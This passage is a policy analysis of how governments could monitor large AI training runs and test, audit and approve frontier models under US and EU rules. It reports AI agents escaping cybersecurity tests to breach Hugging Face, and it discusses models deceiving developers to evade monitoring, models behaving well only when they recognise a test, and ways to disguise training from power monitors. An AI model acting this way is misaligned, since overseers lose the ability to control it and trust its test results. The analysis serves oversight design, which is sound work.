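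This system is useful, but it serves a different purpose. An American developer renting 100,000 chips in Ohio would not trigger an export rule. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and that it had backed a bill to give itself this power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

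FLI wanted these checks to cover all large suppliers of cloud computing and of high-performance components. Even then, a customer could avoid notice by renting a little from each of several providers. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Someone, most naturally the national authority, would still have to combine the totals from different providers. Know-your-customer checks are least useful for companies that train on their own chips, such as Google, which would be checking itself.

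### Advance notice and the thresholds in law

Sales and customer records show who could train a large model, but developers know which training runs are planned. The 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they used mainly biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring reports every quarter. Developers and cluster owners would have reported their plans for the following six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), and the department would then have sent them questions. The proposal kept the 10²⁰ FLOP/s threshold for clusters but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second.

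AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) records a rule that would have required covered companies with nothing to report to confirm that every quarter. This would have helped enforcement, because prosecutors can punish a false statement more easily than a missing one. AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Ansari regards the order as proof that governments can administer reporting based on compute, but it is weak evidence because the quarterly system never started and nobody tested whether companies' figures were accurate.

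Two thresholds in force in late 2026 are 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which also attaches safety duties to its threshold. Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Most developers plan a frontier run for months, so the Commission should receive notice well before a model crosses the threshold. But a company that decides to extend a smaller run could cross it before the notice is due.

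All of these rules rely on developers' own compute figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain lacked any independent technical way to check reported compute or detect an unreported run.

### How often an inspector would have to look

Inspectors could check the figures, but they would have to arrive in time. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that the run achieves 40% of the maximum:

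100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

At that rate, the cluster reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take about 290 days.

| Threshold | Law | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 10,000 chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, mainly biological data | US executive order of 2023 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | Revoked January 2025 |
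| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 3 days | 29 days | In force |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | US executive order of 2023 | 29 days | 290 days | Revoked January 2025 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 29 days | 290 days | In force |

An inspector who visits the larger cluster once a year will probably miss a 29-day run. Visits 29 days apart would always catch part of the run, but perhaps only the last day. To be sure of arriving before the run is half finished, inspectors would have to come about every two weeks. For the smaller cluster, a visit every five months would be enough. The dates should be unpredictable, since an owner who knows them can schedule other work for those days.

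The example also shows a mismatch in the 2023 order. The theoretical maximum of 100,000 such chips is 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the larger cluster is exactly at the reporting level. The smaller one reaches only a tenth of that level and would have stayed off the register, although it could pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in 29 days and train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in under ten months. A register meant to support a 10²⁵ threshold should start at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s or lower.

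During a pause, inspectors would also find "no physical traces" that separate permitted computation from prohibited computation, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) puts it. More visits would not solve this problem. If the chips kept a trustworthy record, inspectors could find out what had happened even after a run had ended.

### Shavit's scheme for catching a training run

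Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, designed such a record in the same month as FLI's letter, and FLI's brief cited his paper. In Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the title refers to a language model from DeepMind. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes a chip and copies the part of the model's weights (its parameters) held in the chip's memory. The owner stores the copy. The firmware keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that nobody could realistically produce from different data. The timing is random because the owner could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.
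2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of each run. It contains the training data in the order of use, the settings, and full copies of the model saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns what. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the chips to a neutral site.
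4. For each hash, the developer must produce a matching snapshot and a transcript that accounts for it. Inspectors take one saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of the training, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two should be very close, but small hardware variations mean that they won't be identical.
5. If the transcript passes, inspectors use it to work out the run's total compute, data and methods, and compare these with the rules.

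A few chips can expose a very large run. Call q the chance that a randomly chosen chip gives the developer away. It equals the share of the developer's chips that took part in the illegal stretch of training, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved at least one snapshot. The chance that n chips all reveal nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ, so to have a 90% chance of catching the developer, inspectors need

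n ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, which gives a chip a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot in 30 days. Suppose a developer has a million chips and trains illegally on 100,000 of them for those 30 days. Then q is about 0.095, and inspectors have to check only 24 chips. If the developer used 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to check 242.

A snapshot taken before a training run crossed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped the run before reaching the limit. Shavit's scheme therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors can compensate by searching for runs that reach half the legal limit.

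Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could detect a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed there were ten million chips. There are now about twice as many, so the same calculation would require over 450 inspectors, which is still a modest number for a worldwide system.

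The technology is harder than the staffing. Shavit presented his scheme as a set of problems to solve. He did not have a reliable way to detect a forged transcript, and other researchers had already fooled an earlier method he drew on. The firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and their owners may not be able to add them.

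### What researchers have built since

Work on training transcripts has made some progress. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that combines quick tests of a model's behaviour during training with occasional demands to repeat part of the run. In tests on language models of between 100 million and 2 billion parameters, the method added little to the trainer's costs. It can also establish whether particular data went into a model. However, frontier models are much larger than those tested, and the method only certifies runs that a developer declares, so it won't find concealed ones.

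Methods of this kind need little computation, but they offer statistical confidence rather than proof, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Cryptographic proofs would provide more certainty but require far more computation. A third option, secure areas built into the chips, is fast but requires the inspector to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be hard for China if the manufacturer is American.

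The chips themselves remain the weakest part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that evidence from inside a chip is the most direct available, but that it faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". An H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers those counters weak evidence against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, a law passed today that relied on these mechanisms could not take effect for five and a half to eight years.

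Several groups have instead tried to detect training from outside the chip, which avoids relying on anything the owner controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work, they could distinguish training, running a model, and other computing with 97% accuracy. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% against one disguise, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning with other work. A second test, which detects when the chip updates the model's weights, raised detection to at least 98%.

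A cheaper source is the ordinary data that chips report about their own activity, such as power and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier trained on more than 100 hours of such data, including 59 training jobs disguised as something else. This approach is about 98% accurate overall, but accuracy falls to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs, and at the lower end an inspector would miss more than half of them.

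These classifiers have to learn what cheating looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work that the operator had declared and flagged anything different. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator who secretly trained a model during the inspector's first recording could cause the monitor to miss hidden training later. Kimpson found that adding 18 contaminated five-second samples to 340 clean ones was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. The monitor also raised no alarms on legitimate work, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs on the chips during the first recording.

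For an authority, putting one meter on the power supply of a whole building would be far more practical than putting a probe on every chip in the country. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which creates a regular rhythm in the site's power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

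They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, which concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, this method also required between 93% and 267% more compute to get an equally good model. If the same increase applied at the frontier, our hypothetical 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days when hidden this way, which would give inspectors more chances to find it.

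This is the most promising result for a regulator, because the method works without new chips and without relying on the owner to be honest. But the power readings came from a simulation, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. The method needs testing at a working data centre before a government relies on it.

### Better algorithms

Even if all of this worked, the authority would still be counting FLOP, and a given capability needs fewer of them as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times less compute each year.

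A dangerous capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow rate, or in under seven months at the fast rate. After two years at the fast rate, the 10,000-chip cluster could produce it in about two hours. A legislature could just about keep up with the slow rate by revising its threshold every session. At the fast rate, the threshold would be out of date before most bills became law, so the regulator would need the power to lower it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not give the regulator that power.

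Lowering the threshold for training runs makes it harder to inspect chips and find hidden sites. Shavit calculated that, for a developer with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check 60 chips a year to catch runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP, but 2,980 for runs a fiftieth of that size and 24,300 for runs the size of GPT-3. Satellites also stop being much help, because a thousand chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and a site that size has cooling equipment like a supermarket's. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will become impossible before monitoring known ones does.

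Proposed treaties reflect uncertainty about where to set the compute threshold. Two would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, while another would ban it above 10²⁴ and start monitoring at 10²². The stricter treaty would leave a larger safety margin as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a capable model, but it would also cover far more ordinary research.

The first reply is that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting compute may therefore also slow algorithmic progress, but this helps only if the restrictions cover experiments as well as the final training run. The second reply, from Shavit, is that the most worrying models may be those at the frontier, which will continue to need large clusters. That is a good reason to keep a compute threshold, since it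 gives the government early warning of new capabilities. However, the threshold does little about a two-year-old capability that a much smaller company can now reproduce.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at use

A developer can also stay under the threshold using existing techniques. *Beyond Training* describes four ways to do this: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a trained model, or spend more computation each time the model answers (inference). None of the threshold laws it examines imposes a duty based on inference.

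Reinforcement learning is difficult to monitor because it falls between training and inference. Much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' queries. A law can count this as training, but it would be harder to distinguish from inference with a power meter, especially if the method relies on detecting the pattern of power use in ordinary training. As one defence against forged transcripts, Shavit suggested that developers commit to their training data before a run starts. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning because the model creates much of the data during the run.

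*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their training and inference compute. A large enough amount of either could then put a model over the threshold. Nobody knows a model's inference compute before release, and it changes with each customer and question. The score might help regulators decide which released models need closer supervision, but it can't replace a threshold that applies before training. A regulator could also ask developers to report large amounts of reinforcement learning and internal inference separately, since both use the same chips it already tracks.

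### Runs split across several sites

The 2023 order counted the chips in each data centre separately. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would have stayed far below the reporting level, even if fast links let them work together as one cluster of 100,000. A domestic register should count linked sites that share work as one, as the November 2026 export rule does.

Detecting a split training run is harder when the sites belong to different companies. Each might contribute a small share of its chips, so a random check of any one company would probably find nothing. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from the combined pool, which takes far more checks. Inspectors who need 60 checks a year for one company with 100,000 chips would need about 6,000 for a pool of ten million. Reinforcement learning makes training runs easier to split because, according to *A Theory of Inference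 Compute Scaling*, the separate machines don't have to exchange updates as often.

Traffic between sites can help reveal undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a hash and a time for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The gateway is only a schematic design so far, but it would make secret cooperation between sites harder without revealing the contents of their messages to inspectors.

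### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reason to worry about this monitoring. Six months of training plans would be very useful to a competitor, and a training transcript contains the developer's data, methods and model. A list of large clusters would also interest spies.

Shavit proposes keeping the raw files away from inspectors. At first, the developer hands over only hashes. Later it loads the real transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The checks run there, and the inspectors learn the results without seeing the data. This protects secrets well in theory, but Shavit concedes that maintaining a compatible cluster could be difficult. Neither side would want the other to supply the machines.

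Power meters seem much less intrusive because they never read any code, but a chip's power use can still reveal details of the model it runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A building's meter that takes two readings a second should reveal much less than a probe that takes ten million, so a regulator should use the slowest meter that is adequate for monitoring. The law could also forbid officials from using the readings for any other purpose.

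Monitoring also costs money. Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% increase in the cost of training far more readily than a 20% increase, and that countries may refuse to join an agreement with very strict checks. A regulator might reasonably start with evidence that is cheap to collect, such as power readings and billing records, and ask for a full transcript only when that evidence shows a discrepancy.

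The scheme protects the general public mainly by covering only specialised data centre chips. Shavit thought that policing people's own computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". But this protection lasts only as long as dangerous training needs those chips. If algorithms improved until a single home graphics card was enough, a government would have to either give up on controlling compute or start inspecting people's homes.

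## Testing, auditing and approving models

Records of chips and power use can reveal that a company is training a large model, but somebody still has to find out what the model can do. At the top of its 2023 brief, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for accredited outside auditors to examine and certify powerful models before developers could deploy them. The rule would cover any model that was general-purpose, took a lot of compute to train, or was meant for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing.

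The auditors would test for risks such as help with weapons and unethical behaviour. To get a certificate, a developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks. It would also have to disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable" and follow set procedures for limiting the harm. FLI did not say who would decide what was tolerable, although certification would depend on that decision.

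FLI based its proposal on the "conformity assessments" in the EU's draft AI Act, which would certify that a high-risk system met agreed standards before deployment and again after any substantial change. The draft required an independent assessor only in some cases, but FLI wanted one in every case. The United States had only a voluntary framework, and FLI complained that it let a company "accept" the risks it created for everyone else.

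Conformity assessment works well when engineers have agreed on the requirements a product must meet. An inspector can check whether a toaster's casing gets too hot because a standard sets the maximum temperature. General-purpose models had no such standard in 2023, and FLI could only suggest that international standards bodies might help to write one. Without a standard, an auditor can describe what a model does but has to rely on personal judgement to decide whether it passes.

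### One model, six checks

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion a year operates in California, New York and Illinois, and plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training starts in February 2028 and takes about 87 days on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Employees begin using the model in May, and the company hopes to sell it from September.

The table shows how a full approval system could handle this model. FLI proposed a risk assessment before training, certification before release and records of incidents. The checks between these steps fill gaps in FLI's proposal.

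| Step | What the developer hands over | Who judges it | Standard | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan, before February | Planned compute, expected abilities, risk assessment, security measures | National authority | The plan deals with each listed risk, and the developer is able to carry it out | No access to the compute until the developer fixes the plan |
| 2. Checks during training, February to April | Test results after each quarter of the planned compute | The authority's technical staff | The model's abilities stay within what the planned safeguards can handle | Training stops until the safeguards improve |
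| 3. Evaluation before internal use, May | The model itself, and a list of the systems it will be able to reach | The authority or an accredited evaluator | The developer's controls would hold even if the model tried to get round them | The model stays in isolation |
| 4. Outside audit, June to August | Unredacted records, staff for interviews, full access to the model | An accredited auditor | The records are accurate, and the auditor can repeat the main tests | No certificate |
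| 5. Release decision, September | The audit report and an argument that the remaining risks are low enough | National authority | A published limit on acceptable risk | Refusal, or release to a small group of customers |
| 6. After release | Incident reports, and notice of major changes to the model | National authority | Reports are prompt and complete, and the certificate still fits the model | Fines, recall or a new assessment |

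The state laws that will apply to this company in 2028 ask for much less.

### Starting a training run

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the company does not need approval to start training. It must publish a safety framework because its revenue is above $500 million and its model will use more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects the model from theft, uses outside evaluators and manages the model's internal use. SB 53 also requires the company to follow the framework.

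The company therefore writes the standard that the state holds it to, and can change that standard. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If tests in May showed that the model had crossed one of the company's own limits, the company could raise the limit, start using the model and tell the public in June. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which this company earns in less than five hours.

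SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of it. Illinois also requires registration. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the statement gives the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. It does not cover what the company is about to train.

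The three laws leave testing during training to the company. In the approval system above, the developer would test the model roughly every 22 days. Early results are useful because a company that has spent only a quarter of its budget loses less by stopping. They can also be falsely reassuring, since a half-trained model may have learned things that it can't yet show when prompted. The developer would have to repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

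For now, officials are most likely to hear about trouble at this stage from an employee. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer outside that group who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of violations and may not help if the company has broken no rule.

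### Why approval at release comes too late

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened during a test, before OpenAI had asked to release anything, so a regulator with full power to refuse a release would not have prevented it. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI called its agents' escapes from cybersecurity tests a "warning shot".

The check therefore has to come before a developer connects a powerful model to tools and a network, even just to test it. Officials want test results before they allow internal use, but the test is itself a risky kind of internal use. A developer could reduce the risk by testing in stages, first on a computer with no outside connection, then inside a copy of a network, and only later with limited access to real systems. Before each stage, the authority would inspect the laboratory's controls on the assumption that the model will try to get around them. Similarly,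 a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has to be secure before the first sample arrives.

Nothing like this exists in state law. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Our company could start using its model in May and send the summary in August. SB 53 gives the office no power to object.

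The law's main disclosure duty comes even later, when a company "deploys" a model. SB 53 doesn't count giving a model to outsiders as deployment if it is mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. This makes sense for disclosure, because a company shouldn't have to publish a report before an outside expert can look for faults. But a safety check triggered by deployment would miss the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened.

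### Who audits, and what they look at

Illinois has the first American law requiring large frontier developers to have outside audits. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. California has passed two laws about auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would have gone furthest.

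| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must large developers have an audit? | Yes, once a year from 2028 | No | Yes, twice a year |
| Who vets the auditors? | The developer, using criteria in the law | A state agency | CAISI, the federal testing institute |
| Status in December 2026 | Signed in July 2026 | Both signed on 9 September 2026 | Split into smaller bills, none of them law |

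The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and assesses its internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor may also examine who is responsible for safety inside the company and whether those people have enough authority. A good audit would catch a company that skipped tests it had promised, but a company that fully follows a weak framework can get a clean report even if its model is dangerous.

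Another weakness is that the audit is annual and isn't tied to any particular model. If our company is audited each January, the auditor visits in January 2028, before training starts, and again in January 2029, when the model has been in use for eight months and on sale for four. Illinois could fix this by requiring an extra audit before a company releases a new frontier model.

The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. A company may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In the version the Senate passed, the redactions apply even when the Attorney General requests access. While it is fair to keep details from the public on these grounds, they are poor reasons to keep them from the Attorney General, who is the state's only enforcer.

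California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven skill at assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether these organisations have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The bill explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

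An earlier version of the bill was closer to FLI's plan. According to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies chosen by the Attorney General would have certified AI models and could have withdrawn certificates. In return, if a certified model injured someone and its developer was sued, the court would initially have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed both the certification and the presumption. Without the certificate, developers have less reason to volunteer for an independent assessment, although some may want one to show to customers and insurers.

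Under AB 1405, the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling or conducting audits of compliance with California law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report misconduct by auditors, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. The first Illinois audits will begin up to a year before the registry is due, and California may still be finishing its criteria for verifiers at that point.

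The Great American AI Act would have let CAISI certify the auditors and applied to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. Unions and consumer groups rejected it almost at once, and industry groups opposed it too, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors moved its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which requires only one audit a year. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a combined bill ready for a vote in December. On 4 December, AP reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

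OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California laws, though MLex notes that they would prefer one federal standard. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was setting up an auditing regime before the necessary standards existed. BSA is right that the standards are immature, but SB 813 gives the state about 16 months to develop its criteria and doesn't force any developer to use them. The objection applies more strongly to Illinois, where auditors will have to start work in 2028 whether or not the standards are ready.

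### Paying for an honest opinion

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to please that client. SB 315 bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. SB 813's criteria are similar and allow payment at reasonable market rates. These rules prevent the crudest pressure, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year.

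Having so few frontier developers makes this worse, as it does for a regulator funded by fees. An auditor with three clients may have to dismiss half its staff if the largest leaves, and the staff will know that. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. A shortage might give auditors some bargaining power, but it also makes them more likely to be former colleagues of the staff they audit.

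AB 1405's rules on auditor independence became weaker as the bill passed through the legislature. An early version banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids them to seek or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, but they could do so as soon as it ends. It also bans audits by people with interests likely to impair their independence.

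A better arrangement would have the developer pay a fee to the authority, which would then choose and pay the auditor. The authority could also change the auditor every few years. The developer would still bear the cost but could no longer reward a friendly report with another contract. None of the laws or drafts in the table appears to do this.

Auditors also need access to enough information to do their work. SB 315 entitles them to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company can require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. These precautions are understandable, because an auditor's laptop would be an attractive target for spies. But without copies, an auditor will find it hard to prove later that the company changed a record. The authority could solve this by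 keeping sealed copies at a secure site and opening them only in a dispute.

### Who decides on release

Our company publishes a report on the model before or when it goes on sale. Under SB 53, the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because the company can wait until launch to publish, outsiders may have no chance to object before the model goes on sale.

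New York's legislators came closer to a release standard in 2025. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned a developer from releasing a model it had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Because the developer still assessed the risk itself, the ban gave it a reason not to look closely. Route Fifty's *Hochul signed watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it largely in the language of California's law, which has no such ban.

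The federal process for reviewing new models is voluntary. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 asking developers for early access to new models. A developer could let officials review a model and then release it regardless of what they found. MLex reports that the administration has been criticized for keeping the details of the process private. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published test is easier to prepare for. But unless the government discloses which models it has reviewed and what standard it used, customers can't tell a model that did well from one that officials never saw.

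If the authority has real power to refuse a release, the September decision might go like this. Tests show that the model can find and exploit serious software flaws. The company has added a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, but the auditor gets past it in two days. The authority refuses a general release but lets a small group of security firms use the model while the company repairs the filter. If the auditor cannot get past the repaired filter in a much longer attempt, the authority can allow a wider release. Officials need a middle option like this because they will be reluctant to ban a product if they can only approve or ban it.

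Approval also has to cover later changes. The EU approach requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and SB 53 requires a new report. However, under SB 53 the developer decides when a change is substantial and explains how in its own framework. In an approval system, the authority should set that test. Otherwise, a company could get a cautious model certified and then gradually turn it into a different one.

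### Reporting what goes wrong

The three states agree more on what counts as a "critical safety incident" than on how quickly a company must report one. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe an incident has happened. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this as one of the RAISE Act's advantages over California's law. A company can spend weeks investigating before it is certain, so the earlier starting point may matter more than the shorter deadline.

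California and Illinois also require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, these reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. New York has set up an office with rulemaking power in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Members of the public can also report incidents to this office, as IRMI notes.

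These deadlines apply only to incidents that fit the definition, and it is narrow. California and Illinois list four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

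A thief could copy our company's entire model without triggering a duty to report, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. Officials would probably want to know about the theft before it caused any harm.

The Hugging Face breach may not count under this definition. It injured nobody and fell far short of catastrophe, so it could only fit the fourth kind of incident, which excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so its lawyers and California's could disagree about whether the test was also designed to elicit deception. If the breach did count, and the reporting period began when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, California's deadline was 4 August. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been 23 July. A simpler definition would cover any unauthorised access by a model to somebody else's system.

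The other 2026 case concerns a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened in June, but notice came only in September, at least nine weeks later. All the deadlines above are much shorter, but they don't start with the access. A 72-hour rule brings the notice forward by months if the developer learns of the incident in June, but changes almost nothing if it learns of it in September.

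A legislature that wants earlier notice therefore has to regulate detection as well. It could require developers to record every outside system their agents contact and to review the records within, say, a week. The reporting period would then start when the review was due, even if nobody had done it. SB 53 also requires developers to report to the state, but not to the organisation whose system their model entered. That organisation can change passwords and warn the people affected, so developers should notify it at least as soon as they notify the regulator.

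Starting in January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies. The summaries would help other developers recognise common failures, as FLI hoped when it asked for public incident records. The first ones may be very short if few incidents meet the definition.

### What a passed test can prove

One clear success in an evaluation is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The tester may have prompted the model badly, given it too little time or left out a tool it needed, and another group may later succeed with the same model.

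Some simple statistics show how weak a clean result can be. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share p of its uses. The chance that n independent tests find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the tests can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If customers use the model ten million times a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. That number is tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are successful help with a biological weapon. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

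Even this calculation is optimistic, since it assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. A model may recognise a test from its artificial setting or repetitive questions and behave well only during the test. If the model recognised 90% of the 3,000 tests, only 300 would measure its normal behaviour, and the true failure rate could be as high as one in 100. If it recognised all of them, testers would have learned only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Criminals make failures more common still, because they search for the rare request that works and then repeat it.

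Testers can make tests look like real work, examine the model's internal calculations, or monitor it after release. AP notes that newer systems do more of their work on their own and reveal less of their internal reasoning, so these methods may be becoming harder to use.

In its letter, FLI called for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A criminal prosecutor has to meet that standard for one past event, but a developer would have to meet it for everything a model might do, including in situations nobody has thought to test. In a brief three weeks later, FLI asked for appropriate precautions and allowed tolerable risks to remain. An Illinois auditor has to decide only whether a company has substantially complied with the law.

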